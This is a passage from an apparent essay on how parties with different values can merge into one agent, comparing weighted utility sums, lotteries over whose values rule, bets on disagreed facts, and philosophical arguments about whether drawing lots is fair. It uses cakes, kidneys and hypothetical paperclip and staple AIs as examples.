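In the flour example, someone has to measure how much cake the flour would make for each party, and under the agreed rule a difference of one part in a thousand decides who gets all of it. So an honest measurement error can give Alice all the cake in a world where Bob should have had it. The commenter's arithmetic is still correct, and it shows that linear parties can have a good reason to want an all-or-nothing agent. Ngo therefore can't reject the weighted sum just because one party ends up with nothing. His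 case has to rest on how the arrangement is affected by error and mistrust.

### Whose values are close to linear?

People may come to have linear values as they get richer, though hardly anyone has linear values about food. Forethought's article on moral public goods has a simple model of this. A person gets a utility of √x from spending x dollars on basic needs and luxuries, and a constant 0.025 from each dollar spent on something like simulations of himself. He spends his first $400 on basic needs and luxuries, because each of those dollars brings him more than 0.025 there, and the rest on simulations. His preferences are therefore curved if he has only $400, but if he has $10,000 he spends 96 per cent of it at a constant return, with no change in his tastes.

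Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the same bargaining procedure can give very different results depending on when the parties use it. If people with such preferences bargained today, they might be content with the goods that satisfy them quickly. Once they are rich, they already have those goods, and what they still want has no limit.

Such wants needn't be altruistic. MacAskill imagines people collecting galaxies like stamps, and the longer essay mentions people who would like 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000. The essay also estimates that billionaires have about $16 trillion in total. At a 5 per cent return, that would bring in $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. Forethought offers this as weak evidence that wealth doesn't make people much more generous. It is even weaker evidence about linearity, because someone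 who keeps the rest might value each extra billion less than the last or just as much.

People who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought rarely change how much of their income they give. Forethought notes that they seem to spend fixed fractions of their income on different aims, whatever those aims cost. The share formula predicts this behavior at η = 1, where each aim gets a share equal to its weight. Someone who valued the aims linearly would instead move his whole budget to whichever gave him the most value per dollar.

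But this evidence concerns how a person divides money among his own aims, not how much he values having more money in total. Suppose someone's utility is the amount he spends on himself raised to the power 0.9, multiplied by the amount he gives away raised to the power 0.1. He always gives away a tenth of his income, and doubling his income doubles his utility. Two such people with different causes would be linear parties when they divided a common fund, even though each splits his own income in fixed proportions. To find out how curved their utilities were, we would have to watch them choose between gambles. People might also keep to fixed fractions out of habit or inattention.

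There are also theoretical reasons to expect linear values. Many people think that the good of helping someone today shouldn't depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies or lived long ago. Forethought cites work by Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson showing that, among theories of population ethics that meet some standard conditions, only those linear in the number of people at a given level of welfare are consistent with this idea. Someone who rejects the idea can still have nearly linear values. If he cares about the total good in the universe and can affect only a tiny part of it, he is like Alice with a thousand cakes at home. That argument doesn't apply to people who care about their own estate or country, because their part of the total isn't tiny.

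Trade may also concentrate resources among parties with linear values. Parties with diminishing returns dislike risk, so they should be willing to exchange large but doubtful claims, such as distant galaxies that may turn out to be occupied, for smaller and safer ones near home. Forethought expects them to give up most of their resources in such trades. Both sides gain, but afterwards parties with linear values hold most of what is left to bargain over, and they have less reason to trade with one another.

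Another commenter on Ngo's post disagreed. He argued that realistic agents have more complicated preferences than a linear taste for one cake, so their frontier is probably curved, and a merged agent that maximises a weighted sum will then suit them well. Treutlein's doubts about matching straight stretches support this view, as do the examples of the tea, the kitchens and the varying flour, in which the frontier bends even though both parties' tastes are perfectly linear. Forethought reports massive uncertainty about what people's preferences will look like in the long run.

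If the frontier is only slightly curved, the weighted sum can divide the resource, but small changes in the weights can greatly change the division. With η = 0.01, the frontier bends everywhere, and each possible division maximises the weighted sum for some pair of weights. To give Alice 60 per cent of the cake, the parties must set her weight at 0.501. If they round it down to 0.50, she gets half, and if they round it up to 0.51, she gets 98 per cent.

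## What does a lottery over whose values rule achieve that a weighted sum cannot?

Alice and Bob can avoid this sensitivity to the weights by drawing lots. They agree on a probability p, and a random draw picks Alice with probability p and Bob with probability 1 − p. The winner's values alone then determine everything. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, call this random dictatorship.

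If there is only a cake to decide about, the winner gets all of it. Alice's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Because her utility is resource-linear, a guaranteed share p of the cake would also be worth p to her, so she is indifferent between the lottery and that share. Bob's expected utility is 1 − p, and he is likewise indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed share of 1 − p. As p rises from 0 to 1, the pair of expected utilities (p, 1 − p) passes through every point on the straight frontier.

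A weighted sum could not represent the difference between Alice and Bob's even split and Carol and Dan's 70/30 agreement, but a lottery can. Alice and Bob set the probability p at 0.5, and Carol and Dan set it at 0.7. Small errors also do less damage in a lottery. If p slips from 0.501 to 0.499, Alice's expected share falls by 0.002 of a cake, whereas the same slip in her weight would lose her the whole cake.

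Cutting the cake would achieve all this too, and the cautious Alice who valued half a cake at 0.7 would much rather have the half than an even chance of the whole. A lottery is more useful when the parties can't divide the prize, or when a share of it is worth nothing to them.

### Paperclips and staples

Dai had such a case in mind when he changed his view of AI mergers in 2008. He imagined two AIs, one whose only goal is to turn the universe into paperclips and one whose only goal is to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both get 0 if a war ruins them or if each peacefully converts half of the universe.

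Neither AI has resource-linear utility, since the first 59 per cent of the universe is worth nothing to it and anything beyond 60 per cent adds nothing. Merging still has much the same result as with the cake. An AI that maximises the sum of the two utilities can reach only one of the goals, so it pursues whichever is more likely to succeed. If the paperclip plan would work with probability 0.95 and the staple plan with probability 0.94, the merged AI makes only paperclips, and the staple maker loses its entire chance because of a difference of one percentage point. If the staple maker knows these figures beforehand, it will refuse to merge. Changing the weights can reverse the choice, but then the paperclip maker refuses.

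Dai concluded that each AI should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50 per cent chance of success. With the figures above, a fair draw does that, giving the paperclip maker a 47.5 per cent chance and the staple maker a 47 per cent chance.

One reader asked why the figure should be close to 50 per cent, since what an AI will accept depends on how it would fare without a deal. Suppose that in a war each AI would have a 30 per cent chance of winning, and there would be a 40 per cent chance that both lose. If the winner of a lottery is certain to reach its goal, any lottery that gives each AI more than a 30 per cent chance is better for both than war. Evenly matched AIs might settle on a fair coin, but a stronger one could hold out for better odds.

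Another reader suggested carrying out the draw by having the two AIs hand over their power, toss a coin they both trusted, and only then build a new AI to maximise the winner's utility function. They would hand over power first because a loser that still had its own resources could go to war after the toss. The new AI would have a single ordinary utility function whichever way the coin landed, so the two AIs would avoid having to merge into an irrational one, which Dai had feared might be necessary.

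### Drawing among weighted sums

Alice and Bob can also hold a lottery between two compromises. With the cake, the pie and the pot of tea, an agent that gives Alice a weight of 0.6 produces utilities of 0.9 for her and 0.5 for Bob, and one that gives her a weight of 0.4 produces 0.6 and 0.8. If they flip a fair coin to choose which agent to build, their expected utilities are 0.75 and 0.65. No weights make that point the only optimum, because it lies halfway along a straight segment of the frontier.

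Alice gets the cake and Bob gets the tea either way, so only the pie depends on this toss. If they tossed instead for whose values rule, each would expect only 0.5, because each would lose half the time and the winner would take what the loser values most.

In an online discussion of AI mergers, a commenter described how to reach any point on the frontier. Weighted sums reach the corners and the points on curved stretches. Using a second sum to break ties in the first reaches some endpoints of flat stretches. A random choice among agents built in these ways reaches the remaining points.

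Another commenter doubted that the tie-breaking step was necessary, because every point on a flat stretch of the frontier is a mixture of the points at its two ends. The step matters only where a flat stretch runs smoothly into a curve. Weights that match the flat stretch leave all of it tied, and any other weights select a point elsewhere, so no single weighted sum selects only the point where the two meet. A tie-break does, in the same way as the successive rounds that Che and colleagues analysed. With finitely many options, the frontier has corners instead of smooth joins, and the parties can leave the tie-break out.

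Lotteries also supply the convexity that the theory of weighted sums assumes. Che and colleagues point out that allowing every lottery over outcomes is one way to secure it. Without lotteries, the paperclip and staple makers can choose from little more than three results: one wins, the other wins, or both lose. Lotteries let them reach every point in the triangle with those results as its corners.

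Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, includes a draw of this kind in his model of two parties who build a machine to act for them both. Before the machine receives any information, it may use a random number to choose one policy, a complete plan for how to act in every situation. The choice is final. With this assumption, Critch proves the textbook result that every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities.

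Critch also explains why that isn't enough for a bargain. When all the points on a flat stretch of the frontier have the same weighted sum, some of them may be worse for one party than no deal. He suggests altering the parties' utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves and only one point maximizes the weighted sum.

When the parties' utilities are nearly linear, his remedy requires weights as precise as those Alice and Bob needed at η = 0.01. Parties who first agree on a division can calculate the weight they need to enough decimal places, but those who bargain over the weights would find it easier to bargain over p.

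### Choosing without a common scale

Unlike a weighted sum, a lottery over whose values rule needs no common scale for Alice's utility and Bob's. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) give the example of two groups of equal size that must choose between options a and b. In the first group, 90 per cent of people prefer a, and in the second, 30 per cent do. If everyone's preference counts for one unit, a has the larger sum. If each preference in the second group counts for three units, b does. Nobody can tell from people's choices which scale is right, because both are consistent with the same choices. If the groups instead pick one person at random, with an equal chance for each group, and let that person decide, the probability of choosing a is 0.6 on either scale.

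The draw also limits the damage from a mistake about the scale. Suppose a whole cake is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, but whoever sets up the weighted sum gets this wrong and the cake goes to Alice. The total is then a tenth of what it could have been. A fair coin gives an expected total of 5.5, and whatever the true scale is, the expected total is at least half the best possible total. Random dictatorship also gives nobody a reason to lie about what they want, which led the philosopher Allan Gibbard to study it in the 1970s.

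Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey go further and argue that a group has to randomise. They apply Harsanyi's idea of respecting unanimity to choices instead of preferences. People waver, so each member chooses each option on a menu with some probability. If every member is at least twice as likely to choose x as y, the group must be too. The same holds for any other linear comparison of probabilities on which all members agree. They prove that the group meets this condition exactly when its choice probabilities are a weighted average of its members', with the same weights for every menu. This is equivalent to drawing a member at random, with the weights as the probabilities, and letting that member choose.

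Their condition counts more things as agreement than it may seem to. Suppose the options are the whole cake for Alice, the whole cake for Bob, or half each. Alice always picks the first and Bob always picks the second, so they "agree" that the chance of choosing half each is zero, and the group must never choose it, even though it is the second choice of both. Resource-linear parties lose nothing, because they value a fair draw for the whole cake as much as half of it. But cautious parties lose an option that both would prefer to the draw. The theorem is a better argument for randomising when the parties must choose between their favourites than when a compromise is available.

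### Can a rational agent want a draw?

The claim that a group should randomise seems to conflict with expected utility theory. If an agent assigns utility U(A) to one result and U(B) to another, a draw between them has a utility of

p · U(A) + (1 − p) · U(B).

The expected utility of a draw between two results is an average of their utilities, so it can't be higher than the larger of them. An expected-utility maximiser may be indifferent between a draw and its better result, but it never strictly prefers the draw. Dai saw this as the source of the problem with his two AIs. Both would agree to merge only if the merged AI preferred a 50/50 chance of reaching either goal to the certainty of reaching one, and standard theory rules out that preference.

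The rule gives Alice and Bob no reason to avoid a draw. Alice assigns 1 to a future in which her values rule, 0.5 to a fair draw and 0 to a future in which Bob's values rule. She ranks the draw between its two possible results, as the theory requires. Bob also ranks the draw in the middle, but he prefers the future in which his own values rule. Alice agrees to the draw because Bob would turn down anything she likes better, not because she likes chance for its own sake, and the same is true of Bob.

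Once Alice and Bob have merged into an agent that maximises the equally weighted sum of their utilities, however, that agent values a coin toss the same as any division of the cake. It would toss a coin if nothing else were at stake, but it wouldn't give up a crumb to do so, and the baker could get it to skip the toss by offering the biscuit. With unequal weights, it would skip the toss even without the biscuit. So Alice and Bob can't build the agent first and trust it to draw lots later. They have to draw lots before they build it, or bind it to the result.

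It is harder to say whether the two of them are rational as a group. Suppose the baker will add a biscuit if they give the cake to either Alice or Bob without a toss, and they toss the coin anyway. They have then shown that, as a group, they strictly prefer a mixture to each of its parts, which violates the independence axiom. Ngo made a similar point about Harsanyi's theorem, under which a group can have a weighted average of its members' utility functions but not a probability distribution over such averages. He admitted that the objection might look like nitpicking.

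*On The Independence Axiom* summarises the usual warning against breaking the axioms, which is that others can turn anyone who does so into a "money pump" by charging him repeatedly for trades that leave him no better off. If Alice won the coin toss against Bob, the group would still prefer another toss to her having the cake, so it would give the baker a crumb to toss again. The same would happen whoever won the next toss, and the tosses would continue until the baker had the whole cake.

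But Alice and Bob wouldn't behave this way. Once Alice has won, she doesn't want to toss again, and Bob has no cake to offer in exchange for another toss. The pump works only on a group that still wants a draw after holding one, and Critch's requirement that the random choice be final rules that out. The mixture rule is therefore a good reason not to build an agent that always wants another draw. It is a much weaker objection to two parties who draw once and keep to the result, provided that Bob, who would gladly toss again for free, cannot force another toss.

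### Bets that work like lotteries

When the parties disagree about facts, a bet on those facts can replace the coin. Suppose Alice and Bob are waiting for a cake and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If they agree that she gets all of it if it is red and he gets all of it if it is green, each expects 0.9 of a cake. An even split or a fair coin toss would give each an expected 0.5. Both will therefore gladly stake the whole cake on its colour, which then determines the winner.

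Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use this example with parties who are a little cautious. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. A fair coin flip for the whole cake is worth 15 to each, so they would rather split it. The bet is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to each, so they prefer it to either the split or the coin flip. To prefer the bet to the split, they must be more than two-thirds sure of the colour, while resource-linear parties need only be more than half sure.

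Linear parties can also gain from a bet when both expect the same colour but one is more confident than the other. Suppose Alice thinks the cake is 90 per cent likely to be red, and Bob thinks it is 80 per cent likely. They could agree that Bob gets the whole cake if it is green and 40 per cent of it if it is red. Alice then expects 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of a cake and Bob expects 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, so both expect more than the half they would get from an even split. A red cake and a green cake are in effect two goods that the parties value differently, like the cake and the tea.

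Critch and Russell prove that no agent with fixed weights can match the bet between the cautious parties. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, she gets the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is between one-third and two-thirds, she and Bob split the cake, and if it is below one-third, Bob gets the cake. At the two borderline weights, the agent could use the colour to break the tie, but one party's expected utility would still be at most 20. With linear utilities and equal weights, every division of the cake gives the same weighted sum, so the bet is optimal, but so is every other policy that wastes no cake.

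An efficient agent has to change the weights as it learns. Critch's main theorem describes how:

1. It judges how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs.
2. It multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to what the agent has since observed.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out red, each weight is multiplied by the probability that person gave to red. Hers becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The ratio is now nine to one, and Alice gets the whole cake. If they had given red the same probability, the ratio would not have changed. Harsanyi's fixed weights are thus the special case in which the parties share their beliefs.

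The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. In his proof, Critch imagines a lottery in which a hidden coin, weighted in the same ratio as the parties, determines both whose beliefs about the world are true and whose utility the agent should maximise. An efficient agent acts as if it were trying to find out how the coin landed.

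Judging each party's prospects by its own beliefs can matter as much as shifting the weights. In a second example, Dai imagined two AIs that find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which each AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units of utility, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 from trying its own guess. If they merge and average their beliefs, the merged AI gives each guess a 45 per cent chance. It expects 1.35 from trying either one and leaves the safe alone, so the original AIs refuse to merge. If each AI cares only about what its own dollar brings it, an agent that follows Critch's rule would try both guesses.

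But the gain from a bet is partly an illusion. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 of a cake, but there is only one cake, so their average shares add up to 1 whatever the true probability of red. In the flour example, by contrast, giving the flour to whoever could make more cake from it did produce more cake. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have no wish to revise their own. He considers this unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence that she hasn't, because she should then learn from him instead of betting against him. Linear parties will stake everything on even a trivial disagreement. If Alice gives red 51 per cent and Bob gives it 49 per cent, each accepts nearly even odds of getting nothing to gain a hundredth of a cake in expectation.

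Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule in a simple simulation of a frozen lake, laid out as a grid. The first party wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed that every move would succeed. The second party wanted it to reach another goal and believed that the ice was slippery and would send a fifth of all moves astray. In a run where every move succeeded, the agent set out towards the second party's goal but turned towards the first party's after eight moves. The second party's beliefs gave eight straight successes only a 17 per cent chance, so the first party's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's. In a run on slippery ice, the first move went astray. The first party had thought that impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and no later evidence could have restored it.

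Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing party's expected reward at each step by running 100 simulations from that point, assuming its beliefs were true. On the slippery ice, the first party's expected reward collapsed after one move. In the other run, the second party still thought it had a good chance until the agent turned away from its goal, when its expected reward fell sharply. Both parties would have accepted the arrangement at the start, but Desai and colleagues warn that the losing party may be tempted to stop cooperating.

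## Is an equal chance before the draw enough for fairness?

The losing party in that simulation had a real chance at the start and ended up with almost nothing. Some philosophers and economists think an equal chance makes this result fair, while others think a chance has no value once it has failed. The dispute goes back to a short comment on Harsanyi's theorem, and most of it concerns indivisible goods, such as a kidney.

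### Diamond's objection

Suppose Alice and Bob both need a kidney, the hospital has only one, and neither has the stronger claim to it. The hospital could give it to Alice outright or toss a coin. If getting the kidney has a utility of 1 for each of them, going without has a utility of 0, and each has a weight of 0.5, then giving it to Alice scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.5. The weighted sum therefore ranks the two options equally.

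The economist Peter Diamond objected in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) that the toss is better because it gives Bob "a fair shake". His objection was to the independence axiom, which implies that a hospital that doesn't mind who gets the kidney must be equally content with a toss. Diamond thought the axiom might bind a person choosing for himself but not a society choosing between people.

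Harsanyi insisted that indifference is the right attitude here. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he called the axioms of rational choice "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions". He argued that anyone who finds the weighted sum too indifferent to equality should keep these axioms and give up the premise that ties the group's ranking to its members' preferences. He warned that giving up that premise would often mean putting equality ahead of people's welfare.

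Economists who side with Diamond usually change the formula instead. As Borah (2019) explains in *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer*, the group puts each person's expected utility through a function that rises more and more slowly, then averages the results. If that function is the square root, the toss scores about 0.71, while giving the kidney to Alice still scores 0.5. Alice and Bob remain ordinary expected-utility maximisers, and only the group breaks the axiom.

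Borah proposes that people may themselves care about fair procedures. In one kind of experiment, a person receives a sum of money that he can't share, but he can give someone else a chance of getting all of it. A significant portion of people do so, and they give away a chance of about 10 per cent on average. Someone who prefers a 90 per cent chance of the money to having it for certain prefers a mixture of winning and losing to winning, which independence rules out. If Alice and Bob had such preferences, they would violate the first premise of Harsanyi's theorem, so it wouldn't apply to them. But the cake example assumes that each cares only about their own share, so their preferences can't justify a toss.

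Another option is to keep all the axioms and count how Bob lost as part of the outcome. "Bob loses a fair toss" and "the hospital passes Bob over" are then different outcomes, and the hospital may prefer one to the other. This removes the contradiction but assumes, without explaining why, that losing a fair toss is better than being passed over.

### The mother who tosses once

If tossing a coin is better than giving the good to either person outright, it isn't obvious why one toss is enough. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, illustrates the problem with a mother who has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. Before the toss, Benjamin gets her to confirm in writing that she prefers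 tossing a coin to giving the treat to Abigail. Abigail wins. Benjamin then shows his mother the note and demands another toss, but she tells him that he has had his chance.

Benjamin's demand assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. On that assumption, his mother's preference should be the same as before, because the treat and the coin are both still there. Machina answered that this assumption is a version of independence applied to choices over time. Someone who rejects independence has no reason to accept the assumption.

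Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, give a more direct reason to refuse a second toss. If Benjamin gets another toss whenever he loses the first, his chance is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and Abigail's is 1/4. A mother who tossed the coin to give them equal chances would defeat that purpose by agreeing to toss again. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention a simpler explanation, that the treat belongs to Abigail once she has won it.

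### Why might a toss be fair?

In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning asks whether a rescuer who can save only one of two people with equal claims has a duty to draw lots. He finds three explanations of why there might be such a duty, and rejects all of them. He thinks the rescuer may draw lots but may also just pick someone.

The philosopher John Broome offers one explanation. Two people with equal claims can't both have the kidney, so some unfairness is inevitable, but each can have a 50% chance of it. Broome called this equal chance "a sort of surrogate satisfaction".

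To test this idea, Henning asks you to imagine that you are one of two people waiting for rescue. The rescuer will either toss a coin or save the person whose name he wrote down earlier, and you don't know whose name it is. You have no reason to give anything up for the toss, because as far as you know your chances are the same either way. Now suppose you are 51 per cent sure that the name is yours. If you want to live, you should hope that he uses the paper. But if an equal chance were a good in its own right, it might matter more to you than one extra percentage point of survival, and you would then hope for the toss despite the greater risk of death. Henning concludes that a chance matters only as a weight in calculating expected utility, and that anyone who treats it as a further benefit is counting it twice. Someone who had just lost a toss would gladly trade any good it had done him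 for a new chance, however small.

This seems decisive against the view that a chance benefits the person who holds it, at least if that person obeys expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson think that people may reasonably value chances differently, so that a half-chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. Two people with a half-chance each would then have more in total than one person who is certain to get the good. This defence doesn't apply to resource-linear Alice, because a half-chance of the cake is worth exactly half a cake to her. Any additional value in the toss would have to matter to someone other than Alice and Bob.

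A coin toss might instead be fair because it keeps bad reasons out of the decision. A racist surgeon who tosses a coin cannot favour patients of his own race. Henning agrees that procedures should keep out bad reasons, but he denies that only a lottery can do it. He adapts an example from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which the rescuer rolls a 365-sided die to choose a date and saves the person whose birthday comes next. If Alice's birthday is a week before Bob's, she wins on about 358 of the dates and he wins on 7, so their chances are very unequal even though prejudice has no influence on the result. The rescuer could also save whoever blinks first. Someone might worry that a hidden bias could affect whom the rescuer picks. Henning replies that the same bias could have affected the rescuer's earlier judgment that the two people had equal claims, and that a fair lottery depends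 on that judgment too.

Picking works for a neutral rescuer, but Alice and Bob have nobody neutral to do it. If Alice picks, she will pick herself. They need a method that neither can control, and it may be enough that neither can predict the result. *Taming Chance* (Elster 1987) gives an old example of two travellers who can't agree on a road and decide to follow the next bird that crosses their path. The travellers can't predict the bird's flight, even though it isn't random in any deeper sense.

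Such methods are open to cheating. Darius and his rivals agreed that the Persian empire would go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place. Darius won by letting his horse meet a mare there beforehand. Elster suggests that one party should propose the event and the other should decide which result favours whom. He also suggests using an event that has already happened, so that nobody can influence it.

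Elster holds that a draw is fair if people believe the device is unbiased. Henning's example of a faulty coin makes this doubtful. Everyone believes the coin is fair, but after the toss scientists find that it was so heavily biased that the loser never really had a chance. Nobody acted from a bad motive, yet many people would think the loser had grounds for complaint.

Henning prefers quotas to lotteries for institutions that face the same choice many times. If a hospital tosses a coin whenever it must choose between saving a man and saving a woman, it may by luck save far more men than women. A quota requiring equal numbers of each would prevent this. Alice and Bob could similarly take turns if they had a cake every week. But if a single draw decides whose values rule, they have no later turn to correct the balance.

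The remaining explanation of why a lottery is fair is consent. If two people have equal claims to a car and agree to toss a coin for it, the winner is entitled to take it, and the loser would break the agreement by protesting. Without that agreement, the toss would have neither effect. A rescuer at sea usually can't ask for consent, so extending this explanation to him requires saying that both people in danger ought to consent. Henning objects that this is circular, because the obvious reason for them to consent is that a toss is fair, which is what consent was supposed to explain. If they would consent only because they feared that the rescuer would otherwise treat them worse, their consent would count for little, like "allowing" someone to hit you because you are afraid he will do something worse.

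This explanation fits Alice and Bob best, because they can agree to a lottery. The odds needn't be equal. Elster mentions an 1832 land lottery in Georgia that gave most citizens one chance and gave orphans and veterans of the Revolutionary War two. But Henning's point about fear still applies when one party is much weaker. If the staple maker accepts a one-in-ten chance because it would almost certainly lose a war, its agreement shows that the lottery is better for it than war, but the odds may still be unfair.

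### Judging chances and judging results

The formula that ranked the toss above giving Alice the kidney takes the square root of each person's expected utility, so it judges the chances that people have before the draw. A group that cared about equal results would take the square root of what each person ends up with, and only then average over the ways the draw could go. The difference is easy to see with a cake, which Alice and Bob can divide. With equal weights, three ways of allocating it score as follows:

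| | Weighted sum | Judged by chances | Judged by results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the cake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fair toss for the cake | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Half each | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The toss is as good as an even split if we judge by chances, but no better than giving Alice the cake without a toss if we judge by results. Many people would rank the toss somewhere between those two options, which requires giving some weight to both chances and results. For example, averaging the last two columns gives 0.50, 0.60 and 0.71.

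Each way of judging violates one of Harsanyi's premises. A group that judges chances strictly prefers the toss to both of its possible results, which breaks independence. Judging results instead lets the group keep independence, but it then sometimes overrules a preference that all its members share. In the earlier flour example, Alice and Bob both expect more cake if all the flour goes to whoever can make more from it. But that plan scores 0.52 when judged by results and an even split scores 0.72, so the group imposes the split even though both of them would rather gamble.

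The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve have defended overruling people in cases like this. They argue that if you know you would make the same choice whatever full information showed, you should make that choice now. An observer who cares about equal results would split the flour whether he knew that it suited Alice better or that it suited Bob better, so he already knows what he would choose with full information. Alice and Bob both like the gamble only because neither knows who will lose.

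The same principle does not support Diamond's toss, because an observer who knew how the coin would land would have no reason to prefer tossing it. It can even give a reason against a toss. In a case adapted from Bradley and Stefánsson, the hospital can either give the kidney to Carol or toss a coin between Alice and Bob. The toss would cause a delay that slightly damages the kidney, so Carol would benefit slightly more from it than the winner of the toss would. With full information the hospital would choose Carol, so by Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle it should choose her now.

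Bradley and Stefánsson think the hospital may reasonably toss the coin if the damage is small enough, since the toss gives two people a substantial chance instead of giving one person a certainty. They point out that full information would defeat the purpose of the toss. If the hospital looked at the coin before deciding which side was Alice's, it wouldn't be giving anyone a chance. They also think the hospital should keep to the result. If it gave the kidney to Carol after all, it would take away the chances it had given Alice and Bob, which were its reason for tossing.

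Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle is more convincing when people simply don't know a fact that matters than when they have deliberately created their ignorance to treat each other equally. In the flour case, the unknown fact is whom the flour suits, so their argument is strong there. But Alice and Bob could answer that they understood the risk and wanted to take it. The disagreement is then about whether an observer may insist on equality on behalf of two people who don't want it.

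### A couple choosing where to live

Garrabrant accepts that a group that cares about fair chances will violate the independence axiom, and he thinks it should. In his example, Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to buy a house and spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would move to Boston if these were the only options.

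Then Bob hears about a job in California, where he could try to save the world. He and Alice think there is an 80 per cent chance that he will get an offer the following week. California is much better for Bob than Boston or Atlanta, and about as good for Alice as Boston. They decide to move to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob does so well in the 80 per cent of cases where they end up in California that Alice should get her way in the rest.

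Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose Atlanta is worth 2 to Alice and 1 to Bob, Boston is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and California is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob. If we add the square roots of their utilities, Atlanta scores 2.41 and Boston 2.73, so Boston wins. With an 80 per cent chance of California, the plan that falls back on Atlanta gives them expected utilities of 1.2 and 8.2 and scores 3.96. The plan that falls back on Boston gives them 1 and 8.6 and scores 3.93, so the Atlanta plan wins. Garrabrant's own rule, which multiplies the expected utilities, reverses in the same way. An ordinary sum favours Boston both times. Under independence, adding the same chance of California to both options could not change which one the couple prefers.

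A critic might try to make money from them. He lets them choose a plan, and they choose the one with Atlanta as the fallback. If the job offer doesn't come, he offers to let them move to Boston instead for a penny. They prefer Boston to Atlanta when those are the only options, so it seems that they should pay. They would then have paid for a city they could have chosen for free.

Garrabrant says they would turn him down. They would have paid the penny if California had never been a possibility, but Bob agreed to give way in this case because he would have done so well in the others. Garrabrant thinks the same holds even if they never discussed a fallback. If Bob got the job and the money for it disappeared overnight, they could ask what they would have agreed on beforehand and move to Atlanta.

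Machina's mother reasons similarly when she counts a chance Benjamin has already had. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports both on one point. It argues that if people value uncertain prospects in their own right, and not just for the outcomes they may lead to, their behavior over a series of choices can't show that they are irrational.

So the couple avoid exploitation, but their policy is hard on Bob. He has lost California and must now give up Boston too, in return for a benefit he never received. They also have to agree on which lost possibilities count. Bob once had a chance of a job in California, but Alice may have had a chance of one in Atlanta years before. If they can count chances that neither of them considered at the time, each will remember the other's.

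One commenter objected to calling these rules a kind of rationality. He agreed that a group might have good practical reasons to use them, because its members may lie or lack information. But he thought people should describe them as mechanisms, institutions or collective decision procedures, not as preferences. He read Harsanyi as proving that only a utilitarian sum can count as a group's preferences, and he thought that talk of a rival kind of rationality confuses people into rejecting the standard axioms.

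Harsanyi's theorem can't settle the matter, because it assumes that the group obeys independence, which Garrabrant denies. For a married couple, the choice of words makes little difference, since they can follow a fair procedure without having a single set of preferences. The distinction becomes important if they build one agent to act for both of them. An agent that maximised the sum of their utilities would move them to Boston as soon as California fell through. If they wanted Atlanta, they would have to bind the agent to the plan itself.

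### A prize that can be shared

Nearly all the arguments for tossing a coin assume that the good can't be divided. Broome offers chances as a substitute because some candidates will get the good and others won't. Bradley and Stefánsson recommend equal chances only if the good can't be divided. Even Henning, who sees no duty to toss a coin for a kidney, agrees that utilitarianism has serious problems with fair distribution when the good can be divided. If Alice and Bob have equal claims to a cake, giving them half each satisfies both claims equally, so they don't need chances as a substitute.

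These arguments therefore support a lottery over whose values rule mainly when the parties' values make the prize indivisible, like a kidney. Dai's paperclip and staple makers, for example, each need 60 per cent of the universe, so half is worth nothing to either, and an equal chance is the most that both can have.

Even when the parties can share, they may agree to toss a coin, and resource-linear parties have no complaint beforehand. Both would prefer the toss if it brought any gain, for instance because one large project wastes less than two small ones. Someone who judges by results would need a much larger gain. Under the square-root formula, the winner's cake would have to be more than twice as large as the one they could have split. In the flour example, the all-or-nothing plan produced less than 5 per cent more cake on average.

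## In what sense is the result an imposition on the loser?

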